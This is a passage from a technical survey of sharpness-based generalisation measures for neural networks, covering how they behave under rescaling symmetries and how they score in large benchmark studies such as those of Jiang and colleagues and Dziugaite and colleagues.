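| 2 | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 45 |
| 10 | (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 25,005 |

Between a = 1 and a = 10, the largest eigenvalue grows 50-fold and the KL divergence about 2,500-fold. The steeper minimum allows less noise, which accounts for one factor of 50 in the KL divergence, and the greater distance accounts for the other. With 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.01, the square-root term of the bound would rise from 0.016 to 0.500. The distance term therefore makes the Gaussian measure more sensitive to rescaling in this example, rather than protecting it.

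The example also shows why the volume is infinite. With a tolerance of 0.005, the product w₁w₂ can lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The part of this region where w₁ is between 1 and 10 has an area of 0.46. The part where w₁ is between 10 and 100 is narrower but longer and has the same area, as does the part for each further tenfold increase in w₁.

### Why an invariant divergence gives a changing bound

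Applying the same change of coordinates to the prior and the posterior leaves the KL divergence between them unchanged, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

Suppose the trained weights are (1, 1) and both distributions have a variance of 0.1 on each weight, which gives a KL divergence of 10. If we multiply the first weight by 10 and divide the second by 10 in every network drawn from either distribution, the variances become 10 and 0.001, and the KL divergence is still 10²/(2 × 10) + 0.1²/(2 × 0.001) = 5 + 5 = 10. The noisy networks also compute the same functions as before, so the whole bound stays the same.

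In practice, researchers fix one prior for all networks, usually with the same variance for every weight. Rescaling a trained network then changes only the posterior. Researchers cannot change the prior to match, because the theorem requires them to choose it before seeing the data, when the scaling factor a is still unknown.

Measuring distance from the initial weights instead of the origin does not solve this. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019) point out in *Normalized Flat Minima* that doing so adds another dependence on scale, and they saw no advantage over the origin in deep networks. Using the initial weights also makes the measure depend on the order of the hidden units. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) describes this second kind of symmetry, in which hidden units swap places together with their weights. A swap leaves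 the eigenvalues and the distance from the origin unchanged, but it can change the distance from the initial weights.

### Normalised sharpness: separate noise for each layer

Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the effect of weight scale to the equal-variance prior, since nothing suggests that weights in different layers should have the same scale. They give each layer its own noise level, and a union bound allows them to choose it from a fixed list after training.

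For a layer with weights W and Hessian trace H, noise of variance σ² raises the loss by about ½σ²H and contributes ‖W‖²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence. The σ² that gives the best trade-off is proportional to ‖W‖/√H, and the resulting cost is proportional to √(‖W‖²H). Adding up the layers gives

matrix-normalised sharpness = Σ √(‖W‖²H).

In the two-weight example, each weight is its own layer. The first contributes √(a² × 1/a²) = 1 and the second also contributes 1, so the measure is 2 for every a.

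This removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but a ReLU network can also be rescaled by a different factor at each hidden unit. Tsuzuku and colleagues give the example of a second layer whose rows are (5, 6) and (7, 8). Dividing the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 changes the rows to (50, 6) and (70, 8). The Euclidean norm of the layer's weights rises from 13.2 to 86.6, although the network still computes the same function.

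Their full measure, normalised sharpness, therefore gives the weight in row i and column j a noise variance of (σᵢσ′ⱼ)² and minimises, for each layer,

Σ [Hᵢⱼ(σᵢσ′ⱼ)² + Wᵢⱼ²/(σᵢσ′ⱼ)²],

where Hᵢⱼ is the curvature along that weight. This becomes a convex problem in the logarithms of the noise levels, so gradient descent can solve it. The curvatures come from random noise: shift the weights by a small random vector in both directions, subtract the two gradients, and multiply each entry by the corresponding entry of the noise. Averaging over several draws gives the diagonal of the Hessian, at a cost of two gradients per draw. Negative estimates become zero.

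The result can rank networks, but a valid bound must also account for the choice of noise levels. Tsuzuku and colleagues allow each level to be any positive floating-point number, which adds about 21.5 nats per level to the KL term if the numbers are 32-bit. A layer with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns needs 2,000 levels, which add 43,000 nats. With 50,000 training examples, that alone makes the square-root term 0.66. Choosing each level from a list of 100 values would reduce the addition to about 9,200 nats. The addition is the same for all networks with the same architecture, so it does not affect their ranking.

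Tsuzuku and colleagues tested normalised sharpness on networks trained with between 0% and 100% random labels, with 100 runs for each combination of network and dataset. For a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the gap in accuracy was 0.911, compared with 0.708 for the Hessian trace. However, they computed normalised sharpness with normalised outputs and the trace with ordinary cross-entropy, so some of the improvement may come from normalising the outputs rather than the weights. The comparison is also weaker because it relies on random labels.

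### Adaptive sharpness: disturbances in proportion to weight size

Kwon, Kim and colleagues proposed a simpler repair in *ASAM* (2021). Adaptive sharpness keeps the worst-case search but measures each shift relative to the size of its weight. In the notation of da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, it is the largest value of

L(w + d) − L(w), subject to ‖d/|w|‖ ≤ ρ,

where the division is separate for each weight. To compute it, write each shift as dᵢ = |wᵢ|uᵢ and search over vectors u of length at most ρ. The search takes about as much computation as for ordinary epsilon-sharpness.

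In the two-weight example, the disturbed weights are a(1 + u₁) and (1 + u₂)/a. Their product does not contain a, so the loss as a function of u is the same at every equivalent minimum. Its Hessian at u = 0 has all four entries equal to 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 for every a. The scale factors also cancel for any other symmetry that multiplies individual weights by positive numbers, including one with a separate factor for each hidden unit.

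One weakness is that a weight of exactly zero cannot move, however steep the loss is in its direction. This matters for pruned networks, which have many zero weights. Another version divides by the length of a whole convolutional filter instead, so a zero weight can move if any other weight in its filter is non-zero.

Researchers soon applied adaptive sharpness beyond small image networks. *TransGeo* (2022) uses it to train a transformer that locates photographs, because the scale of the weights varies widely in transformers.

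### Relative flatness: curvature and size of one layer

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from the features, the inputs to a chosen layer. If W is the layer's weight matrix and φ its vector of features, then W(φ + Aφ) = (W + WA)φ. Disturbing the features by Aφ therefore has the same effect as disturbing the weights by WA, which grows with the weights. Averaging the rise in loss over random rotations A leads to

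relative flatness = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ × Tr(H_st),

where w_s and w_t are rows of W, ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ is their inner product, H_st is the block of the Hessian for those two rows, and the sum runs over all pairs of rows. Despite its name, a larger value means a sharper minimum. In the two-weight example, the value is 1 for either layer and every a.

The measure is invariant to rescaling layers and most individual units. Rescaling the chosen layer's input features does change it, unless each feature is standardised first. The theorem uses each feature's variance for this, but cancelling the scale requires the standard deviation. The measure uses only one layer's Hessian blocks, so it takes less computation than a measure for the whole network.

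Petzka and colleagues also prove a link between relative flatness and the generalisation gap if the training examples represent the data well and labels stay the same under small changes to the features. They tested the second condition on artificial data, with 100 datasets of 500 examples for each degree of separation between the classes. The correlation between relative flatness and the gap grew as the classes moved apart, and it disappeared when the condition failed. For 110 minima of LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap than the Hessian trace, the weight norm or a PAC-Bayes measure did.

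Researchers have used an upper bound on the last layer's relative flatness because it is easy to compute. For one example with features h and predicted probabilities p, the bound is ‖W‖²‖h‖²(1 − ‖p‖²). *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that this bound can change under a different symmetry, which adds the same vector to every row of W. This shifts all the logits equally, so the probabilities don't change. The exact relative flatness doesn't change either, but the bound can become arbitrarily large.

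With two classes, a single feature equal to 1, and weights of 0 and 0.693, the class probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The exact relative flatness is 0.107 and the bound is 0.214. Adding 10 to both weights leaves the exact value at 0.107 but raises the bound to 95.3. Subtracting the weight matrix's average row from every row before computing the bound removes its dependence on such shifts. In this example, it also lowers the bound to the exact value of 0.107.

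Opazo tested the consequences on 45 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair gave the same predictions, but one had a shift that made the bound 100 times larger. After one training step with the bound as a penalty, the predictions differed in all 45 pairs. In each of the five pairs of fully trained CIFAR-10 networks, the largest difference in a predicted probability was between 0.990 and 1.000. With the centred version of the bound, the predictions in each pair still matched almost to numerical precision.

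The hundredfold shift was deliberate. In ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the uncentred bound started only 10% to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay then reduced the difference. But setting one class's weights to zero, a common convention, doubles the bound on average. Even the centred bound is not an accurate estimate. In networks trained on modular addition, it was 103 to 108 times the exact value.

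### Measuring changes in the function instead of the weights

Another approach is to measure how far the predictions move when the weights change. *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) relates changes in the loss to changes in the probability distribution that the network represents. Such a measure can be invariant to any smooth change of coordinates, not only to rescaling.

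The simplest form of the idea uses the Fisher information matrix F. For a small shift d of the weights, ½dᵀFd is approximately the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. One can then measure sharpness as the largest rise in loss among shifts with dᵀFd ≤ ρ², excluding directions that leave the predictions unchanged. The curvature in this geometry is the largest λ that satisfies Hv = λFv for some direction v.

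In the two-weight example, treating the output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 makes F equal to H, so λ is 1 for every a. However, this simple form cannot rank networks that fit the training data perfectly under squared loss, because H equals F at every such minimum and they all score 1. Ranking them requires additional information. F is also as large as the Hessian, so in practice one needs an approximation or an iterative method.

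*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) treats all equivalent weight settings as a single point. These points form the quotient, and quotient flatness is the trace of the Hessian on it. In the example, the only coordinate left is the product c = w₁w₂, and the loss is (c − 1)²/2. Its curvature is 1 for every a. The curvature still depends on how one measures distance in the quotient. Measuring distance by relative changes in the weights gives 2, as for adaptive sharpness.

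When a network trained with squared loss fits its data perfectly, quotient flatness equals the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. Miyagawa proves that quotient flatness is at most 2B/η, for batch size B and learning rate η, if small deviations from the minimum do not grow on average during stochastic gradient descent. With a batch size of 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 100.

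A second theorem bounds the error on new data. Its assumptions include that most new inputs lie close to a training input and that the network is exactly linear near each training input. Miyagawa tested the bound by training very small networks on 25 examples with four input dimensions. All 28 networks that fitted the data had errors below the bound, but Miyagawa drew the test inputs from small balls around the training inputs, which guaranteed the first assumption. The experiment does not test whether quotient flatness ranks larger networks correctly.

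### Rényi sharpness: the shape of the spectrum

Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Rényi Sharpness*, remove scale by dividing it out. They take the eigenvalues of one layer's Hessian, divide each by the trace to get shares pᵢ that add up to 1, and compute the Rényi entropy of the shares,

(1/(1 − α)) × ln Σ pᵢ^α.

Rényi sharpness is the negative of this entropy. The order α is a positive number other than 1, and Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.5 or 1.5, depending on the shape of the spectrum. Rescaling a layer multiplies all its eigenvalues by the same factor, so their shares of the total stay the same. Rescaling individual units generally changes the shares, because it affects some eigenvalues more than others.

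Rényi sharpness of order 0.5 is −0.47 for eigenvalues of 9 and 1, and −0.69 for two eigenvalues of 5, so the uneven pair is sharper. Multiplying both pairs by 100 changes neither value, because Rényi sharpness measures how unevenly curvature is distributed among directions, not how much there is. For the two minima A and B in the previous section, treated as single layers, an order of 1.5 gives −0.29 for A, whose curvature is almost all in one direction, and −9.21 for B, whose curvature is equal in every direction. This ranks A as sharper, as epsilon-sharpness does, while the trace ranks B as sharper.

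Estimating the entropy requires multiplying the Hessian by many random vectors, separately for each layer, but doesn't require the full matrix. Zhang and colleagues compared Rényi sharpness with several other measures on ResNets and a small vision transformer, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and found that it had the strongest rank correlations. They reported the order α that gave the highest correlation, which favours a measure with an adjustable setting over one without, such as the trace, although they also searched 13 radii for ordinary and adaptive sharpness. Their rule for choosing α from the spectrum agreed with the best order in 1,451 of 1,630 cases. Using this rule to fix α before looking at test results would make the comparison fairer.

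### Symmetries in transformers

Transformers have a larger set of symmetries, and adaptive sharpness removes only some of them. In attention, the part of a transformer that relates different positions in the input, two weight matrices G and H (not the Hessian) affect the output only through the product GHᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing G with GM and H with H(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. If each matrix has 64 columns, M has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and adaptive sharpness removes the effect of only the 64 that rescale columns.

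Adaptive sharpness can change when weights are rotated, even if the function stays the same. Let g and h each contain two weights, and let the loss be (g·h − 1)²/2. At g = h = (1, 0), the largest eigenvalue for adaptive sharpness is 2. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives g = h ≈ (0.707, 0.707), which leaves their product and the function unchanged but halves the eigenvalue to 1.

Da Silva and colleagues therefore define geodesic sharpness, a worst-case measure on a quotient space that removes the whole attention symmetry. Shifts follow curved paths instead of straight lines, and their size depends on the position in the quotient. Keeping only the first-order part of the paths gives adaptive-type measures. The method needs gradients and operations on small matrices, but no Hessian.

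They tested two versions, which measure distance in slightly different ways, against the generalisation gap. The table gives Kendall's tau.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 diagonal linear networks | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 image classifiers fine-tuned on ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 language models fine-tuned on MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

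The correlations are stronger in all three cases, so removing the symmetry seems to reveal something that adaptive sharpness misses. But sharper networks had smaller gaps in the first two collections and larger gaps in the third. Da Silva and colleagues do not know why the sign changes, and say that this limits the measure's use for prediction. Someone with a new task could not tell whether to choose the sharper or the flatter network.

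### Comparing the repairs

| Measure | Value at (a, 1/a) | Symmetries removed | Main computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | a² + 1/a² | None of those above | Products with the Hessian |
| Matrix-normalised sharpness | 2 | Rescaling of layers | Hessian trace of each layer |
| Normalised sharpness | 4 | Rescaling of layers and units | Hessian diagonal and a convex problem for each layer |
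| Adaptive sharpness | 2 | Any positive rescaling of single weights | Worst-case search |
| Relative flatness | 1 | Rescaling of layers, and of units after standardising features | Hessian blocks of one layer |
| Fisher-based sharpness, simplest form | 1 | Any smooth change of coordinates | Products with the Hessian and Fisher matrices |
| Rényi sharpness | 0 | Rescaling of layers | Many products with each layer's Hessian |
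| Quotient flatness | 1 or 2 | The symmetries chosen for the quotient | Output gradients, for squared loss and a perfect fit |
| Geodesic sharpness | 2 at small radii | Rescaling and the attention symmetry | Worst-case search with small matrix operations |

The different constants have no meaning in themselves, and values from different measures are not comparable. For an ordinary ReLU network, adaptive sharpness is the easiest correction to add to an existing worst-case search, and normalised sharpness is best suited to an average over random noise. For a transformer, neither removes the effect of all the known symmetries.

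### The scale of the outputs

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence but not its choice of class. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits lower the cross-entropy, and large enough logits also lower the sharpness. The corrections above don't generally remove this effect on sharpness, because scaling the logits changes the predicted probabilities and so is not a rescaling symmetry.

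Suppose a two-class network has a single weight w and a feature equal to 1, so the correct logit exceeds the other by w.

| w | Cross-entropy | Curvature | Curvature × w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.420 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.021 |

From the first row to the last, the curvature falls by a factor of about 300, although the classification never changes. The last column shows curvature relative to the size of the weight, as adaptive sharpness does, and this relative curvature still falls by a factor of 20. The loss has no minimum at any finite w, so without a penalty on large weights, a network that trains for longer can look flatter just because its logits have grown.

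Scaling up the logits changes the gap in cross-entropy but not the gap in error rate. On a misclassified test example where the correct logit is 2 below the incorrect one, the loss is 2.1. Multiplying the logits by four raises it to 8.0. Sharpness on the training data then falls while the gap in loss widens, which can make the two negatively correlated. A study should therefore state which gap it uses.

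Tsuzuku and colleagues remove the output scale with logit normalisation, dividing each example's logits by their standard deviation across the classes before applying cross-entropy. Suppose there are ten classes, and the correct logit is a positive number z while the others are zero. The standard deviation is then 0.3z, so the normalised correct logit is 3.33 and the loss is 0.278 for every z.

This method has two side effects. With only two classes, the normalised logits always differ by exactly 2, so the loss is 0.127 for every correct answer and 2.127 for every wrong one, with no useful curvature. With any number of classes, the trained weights are usually not at a minimum of the normalised loss, because training minimised a different loss. At a small radius, the slope that remains can dominate a worst-case search.

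An alternative is to divide all of a network's logits by one constant, such as their average standard deviation over the training set, and keep that constant fixed while perturbing the weights. This preserves differences in confidence between examples and works for two classes. Measuring the error rate instead of the loss removes the direct effect of confidence, but larger last-layer weights still make noise of a fixed size relatively smaller.

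### Folding batch normalisation into the weights

Batch normalisation introduces another arbitrary scale. During training, it subtracts the batch mean μ from each unit's input and divides by the batch standard deviation s, then multiplies by a learned number γ and adds another, β. Multiplying all the unit's weights and its bias by 10 also multiplies s by 10, so the output stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. But the curvature along those weights falls by a factor of 100.

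Dinh and colleagues analyse weight normalisation, which divides a weight vector by its own length, and expect batch normalisation to behave similarly. They can make any minimum look as flat or as sharp as they like by changing the vector's length before normalisation. The same change can make even epsilon-sharpness in a random subspace arbitrarily low.

After training, the network normally uses fixed averages for μ and s. A linear or convolutional layer with weights w and bias b, followed directly by batch normalisation, is then equivalent to a single layer with

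w′ = γw/s and b′ = β + γ(b − μ)/s.

Folding means replacing the two steps with this single layer before measuring sharpness. Suppose one copy of a network has a stored weight of 0.5 with s = 2, another has a stored weight of 5 with s = 20, and γ is 1 in both. The folded weight is 0.25 in both copies. Without folding, noise of 0.01 on the stored weight moves the effective weight by 0.005 in the first copy but only 0.0005 in the second, so the second looks 100 times flatter along that weight. After folding, the same noise has the same effect in both.

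The order of the steps matters:

1. Switch the network to its fixed averages, and fold each normalisation step into the layer before it.
2. Check that the folded network gives the same outputs as the original.
3. Normalise the logits, if the loss is cross-entropy.
4. Apply a measure that is invariant to rescaling, since the folded ReLU layers can still exchange scale with one another.

Recomputing μ and s after each disturbance would cancel part of the disturbance's effect and give a different measure, so a comparison should either recompute them for every network or for none. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, computes its mean and standard deviation separately for every input. One can fold its γ and β into the next linear layer, but not the division by s.

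### Invariance and prediction

A measure can be invariant to rescaling and still predict generalisation poorly. For example, a measure that gives every network the same value is invariant to every symmetry but predicts nothing. In Petzka and colleagues' test on 110 minima, the Fisher-Rao norm, which combines the size of the weights with the size of the gradients, was the only competing measure invariant to rescaling. It had the weakest correlation with the generalisation gap of all the measures tested. Adaptive sharpness is also invariant to rescaling, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation.

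A measure that depends on scale can still predict generalisation well for networks trained in similar ways, if training gives them similar scales. Dinh and colleagues prove that good networks have extremely sharp equivalents, but they do not prove that ordinary training finds them. Petzka and colleagues found that the correlations for scale-dependent measures fell significantly after they artificially rescaled the networks. A good correlation for such a measure therefore holds only for the training method that produced the networks, and changing the optimiser, weight penalty or normalisation could remove it.

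## Testing the measures across thousands of small image networks

A measure can rank one collection of networks well and fail on another, so a useful test needs networks trained in many different ways. It also needs a scoring method that does not rate a measure highly just because it correlates with a training setting. Jiang and colleagues designed the best-known test of this kind, and later researchers reused and criticised their method.

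### Building the pool of networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training:

- batch size (32, 64 or 128)
- dropout, the share of units switched off at random during training (0, 0.25 or 0.5)
- depth (2, 4 or 8 blocks of three convolutional layers)
- width
- learning rate
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights
- optimiser (stochastic gradient descent with momentum, Adam or RMSProp)

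Each of the seven hyperparameters had three values, and every combination gave one network, for a total of 3⁷ = 2,187 CIFAR-10 networks. The whole pool was trained five times, and once more on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01. If training instead runs for a fixed number of passes through the data, some networks fit the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone can then predict the generalisation gap. They discarded the networks that never reached 0.01, fewer than 5% of the total. The common stopping point removed most of the problem, but they estimated the loss from 100 random batches, so the final values still differed slightly. These differences had a Kendall's tau of 0.15 with the generalisation gap, so a measure with a tau of about 0.15 may reflect only how far training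 went.

They also left out data augmentation, because networks trained with it generalise better but often cannot reach a loss of 0.01. A measure could then rank those networks correctly just by tracking their higher training loss. They folded batch normalisation into the weights before computing any measures.

### Overall tau and the per-hyperparameter average

The simplest score is Kendall's tau over all the networks, but a measure can do well on it just by tracking depth, because deeper networks in this pool had smaller generalization gaps. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that perfectly identified depth, and guessed at random between networks of equal depth, would have a tau of 0.362.

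Their alternative changes one hyperparameter at a time:

1. Choose a hyperparameter, such as batch size, and fix the other six. This leaves three networks that differ only in batch size. Calculate tau for these three.
2. Repeat this for every combination of the other six, up to 729 in all, and average the results. This is the measure's score for batch size.
3. Do the same for the other hyperparameters, and average the seven scores.

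The measure that identifies only depth scores 0.11 on this per-hyperparameter average, because it does no better than chance on the other six hyperparameters. When only three networks are ranked and there are no ties, tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so individual values mean little until they are averaged.

To show what a good score looks like, Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the true gap. With noise of two percentage points, the overall tau was 0.714 and the average was 0.487. With five points, they were 0.438 and 0.256. The average is lower because networks that differ in only one setting often have similar gaps, so a little noise can reverse their order.

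### The conditional information test

The per-hyperparameter average controls for six settings at a time, but a measure could still follow each setting, as sharpness follows batch size, without having any link of its own to the gap. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a test based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

1. For each pair of networks, record which has the higher value of the measure and which has the larger gap.
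2. Choose up to two hyperparameters, and group the pairs by the values of those hyperparameters.
3. Within the groups, calculate how much the order of the measure reduces uncertainty about the order of the gaps. Divide by the uncertainty that was there to begin with, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat for every choice of hyperparameters, and keep the lowest result.

If a measure only reflects batch size, grouping by batch size should bring its score close to zero. The best sharpness measure scored 0.054, meaning it removed only about 5% of the uncertainty under the least favourable grouping. The true gap scored 0.050 with five points of noise and 0.164 with two points.

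The test ignores the direction of the relationship. A bound based on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer can stretch its input, scored 0.036 even though its overall tau was −0.537. The bound was informative about the gap, but networks with higher values tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

A positive score is also weaker evidence of causation than it looks. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) points out that controlling for two hyperparameters at a time does not rule out the possibility that three or more jointly affect both the measure and the gap. The method cannot control for all seven hyperparameters, because no uncertainty would be left to explain.

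### Scores for the sharpness measures

The table covers four sharpness measures. Two are bounds that use the origin as the reference point and disturb all weights equally. The other two have no distance term. They disturb each weight roughly in proportion to its size, and their value is the inverse of the largest disturbance that keeps the training error at or below 10%. For comparison, the table also includes a measure of weight size that involves no disturbance. It sums the layers' squared norms after the layers are rescaled to have equal norms, so it does not change when layers exchange scale.

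| Measure | CIFAR-10, overall tau | CIFAR-10, average | SVHN, overall tau | SVHN, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, origin | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.518 | 0.365 |
| PAC-Bayes bound, origin | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.371 | 0.319 |
| Inverse worst-case radius, weight-proportional | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.568 | 0.517 |
| Inverse Gaussian noise level, weight-proportional | 0.365 | 0.315 | 0.567 | 0.336 |
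| Balanced weight norm | 0.418 | 0.378 | 0.593 | 0.407 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 | −0.193 | −0.150 |

The weight-proportional worst-case radius had the highest average on both datasets. An average of 0.516 means it ordered about 76% of pairs correctly when one setting changed, slightly better than the true gap with two points of noise. When several settings changed at once, its score on CIFAR-10 was much closer to that of the true gap with five points of noise.

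The balanced weight norm can be computed without a search or added noise, yet it beat the PAC-Bayes bound in all four columns and the worst-case bound in three. A study that reports a correlation for a sharpness measure should therefore also report one for an easily computed norm like this. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether measuring the loss around the minimum added anything.

The averages varied little between the five CIFAR-10 runs, with standard deviations of about 0.005, so the differences between the four sharpness measures are not due to random starts. But every run used the same hyperparameter values and stopping point. When training stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the average fell to 0.218 for the worst-case bound and 0.243 for the PAC-Bayes bound, which reversed their order. The average for the weight-proportional worst-case radius halved, to 0.256.

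### Where the measures disagree

The scores for individual hyperparameters on CIFAR-10 differ far more than the averages. The last column scores a rule of thumb for each hyperparameter. Under these rules, smaller batches, higher learning rates, and more dropout, depth, weight decay and width reduce the gap, and momentum gives a smaller gap than Adam, which gives a smaller one than RMSProp.

| Setting changed | Worst-case bound | PAC-Bayes bound | Worst-case radius, weight-proportional | Gaussian noise, weight-proportional | Rule of thumb |
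|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.490 | 0.652 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | −0.076 | 0.148 | −0.215 | 0.969 |
| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.505 | 0.733 |
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.546 | 0.824 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.341 | 0.297 | 0.186 | −0.055 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.564 | 0.741 | 0.147 | 0.735 |
| Width | 0.185 | −0.086 | 0.269 | 0.195 | 0.171 |

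All four measures do reasonably well on batch size, where Keskar and colleagues first noticed the pattern. They do badly on dropout. More dropout almost always reduced the generalization gap, but three of the four sharpness measures tended to be higher for networks with more dropout, which made them worse than guessing for choosing a dropout rate.

Part of the reason may be weight size. The squared length of the weight vector scored −0.516 on dropout, so networks with more dropout tended to have larger weights and smaller gaps. Making the disturbance proportional to weight size improves the worst-case score from −0.359 to 0.148 but worsens the Gaussian score from −0.076 to −0.215, so weight size cannot be the whole explanation.

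Weight decay shows the same split. The weight-proportional worst-case radius ordered about 87% of pairs correctly, but its Gaussian counterpart ordered only 57%, although both account for weight size and use the same 10% limit on training error. The PAC-Bayes bound with equal noise on every weight did much better than this Gaussian measure, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.564, or about 78% of pairs. Correcting for scale helped the worst-case measure on weight decay and harmed the average-case one, for reasons that remain unclear.

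Comparing a measure with the rule of thumb for a setting shows whether the measure would be useful in practice for that setting. The optimiser is the only setting for which all four measures clearly beat the rule. But a sharpness measure is a single number that applies to every setting, whereas the rules can't be used to compare, say, a deeper network with one trained at a higher learning rate.

### A better proof can make a worse ranking

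The choice of reference point in the PAC-Bayes bound affects the per-hyperparameter average even more than the overall tau. Over the five CIFAR-10 runs, moving the reference point from the origin to the initial weights cut the mean of this average from 0.366 to 0.069. The learning-rate score fell from 0.724 to 0.043, and the weight-decay score fell from 0.560 to −0.176.

The distance term is the cause, as it was for the overall tau. The squared distance from the initial weights alone had an average of −0.343, including −0.725 for learning rate and −0.837 for dropout. Networks that moved further during training tended to generalise better, so penalising that distance makes the ranking worse. Jiang and colleagues suspected weight decay, which pulls the weights towards the origin, but the correlation was still negative among networks trained without it. The squared distance from the origin had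 an average of only 0.053, so using it neither helps nor harms the ranking much.

The weight-proportional measures show an even larger difference between what is proved and what predicts. The inverse radii in the tables are not bounds. Jiang and colleagues also derived full bounds from the same disturbances, and all four had negative averages over the five runs:

| Version | Worst-case | Gaussian |
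|---|---|---|
| Inverse radius or noise level alone | 0.512 | 0.316 |
| Full bound, origin | −0.058 | −0.126 |
| Full bound, initial weights | −0.545 | −0.134 |

The KL divergence is the main cause. The posterior's noise varies from weight to weight but the prior's does not, which adds a penalty for every weight. In the Gaussian bound's numerator, this penalty averages at least about ¼ ln(1 + 1/σ′²) per weight, where σ′ is the noise level relative to weight size. For σ′ = 0.5, this lower bound is about 0.40.

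A deeper network has more weights and so a higher bound, although deeper networks had smaller gaps in this pool. All four full bounds scored −0.907 on depth, the same as counting the weights. The bounds that use the origin as the reference point still scored low when depth and width were left out. Over the other five hyperparameters, the worst-case bound averaged 0.13, compared with 0.51 for the radius alone. The Gaussian bound averaged 0.04, compared with 0.23 for the noise level alone.

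In Jiang and colleagues' single-run results, the two Gaussian bounds score 0.052 and 0.284 instead. Those rows have depth scores of about 0.9 and closely match a differently labelled variant in the five-run results, so they probably come from a different formula. Anyone quoting a score for "the weight-proportional PAC-Bayes bound" should specify the version.

The quantity in the theorem ranks the same networks worse than chance, so a correlation between the inverse radius and generalisation is not evidence that the theorem explains generalisation. The theorem also does not support using the radius alone.

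### When an average hides a failure

Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging itself. They argue that a theory of generalisation should hold under all the conditions it claims to cover, and that an average can hide the conditions where it fails. Suppose a measure always predicts the right order under nine sets of conditions and always predicts the wrong order under a tenth. Its average tau is 0.8, which looks excellent even though the measure would mislead anyone working under the tenth set.

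A support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, illustrates the problem. A valid bound on its error uses the length of its weight vector, but doubling the vector changes neither the classifications nor the error. The length is useful because of how the algorithm chose the weights, so it stops being useful once something else changes it.

Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks similar to those of Jiang and colleagues, varying the learning rate, depth, width, dataset and number of training examples. There were 1,000 combinations with ten random seeds each. Their method works as follows:

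1. Take two combinations that differ in one setting, such as two blocks of depth against three. They call this pair an environment.
2. Compare each of the ten networks from one combination with each of the ten from the other, giving 100 comparisons.
3. Drop comparisons where the two gaps are too close for the test set to establish their order, give the remaining ones more weight the further apart the gaps are, and drop environments with too few left.
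4. Calculate the sign-error, the weighted share of comparisons in which the measure predicts the wrong order.
5. Report the highest sign-error across all environments, not only the average.

With 10,000 test images, the rule in the third step drops differences of less than about two percentage points. This left only 328 of 4,000 environments as evidence on width. Some of the low width scores in Jiang and colleagues' study may therefore reflect noise in the test error rather than faults in the measures.

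The study covered 24 measures, including six based on PAC-Bayes but no worst-case sharpness measure. All 24 had a highest sign-error of 1, meaning that each measure had at least one environment in which it predicted the wrong order in every comparison.

The noise level in proportion to weight size was good at predicting the effect of going from three blocks to four, but failed completely from four to five. Almost all its failures on depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. In Jiang and colleagues' pool, the same kind of measure scored 0.896 on depth. In the newer pool, no measure did much better than chance on depth for CIFAR-10, even on average. The two studies used different depths, and most of Jiang and colleagues' networks used dropout, while none of the newer ones did. A high score for depth may therefore not carry over even to similar networks on the same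 dataset.

For the PAC-Bayes bound with the origin as the reference point, Dziugaite and colleagues traced the failures on SVHN to particular combinations:

- On depth, it failed in ten environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and only 6,250 training examples.
- On width, it failed in 16 environments, all with the shallowest networks, high learning rates and less than the full training set.

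Outside these cases, the bound predicted the effects of depth and width on SVHN almost perfectly, which a single average would not show.

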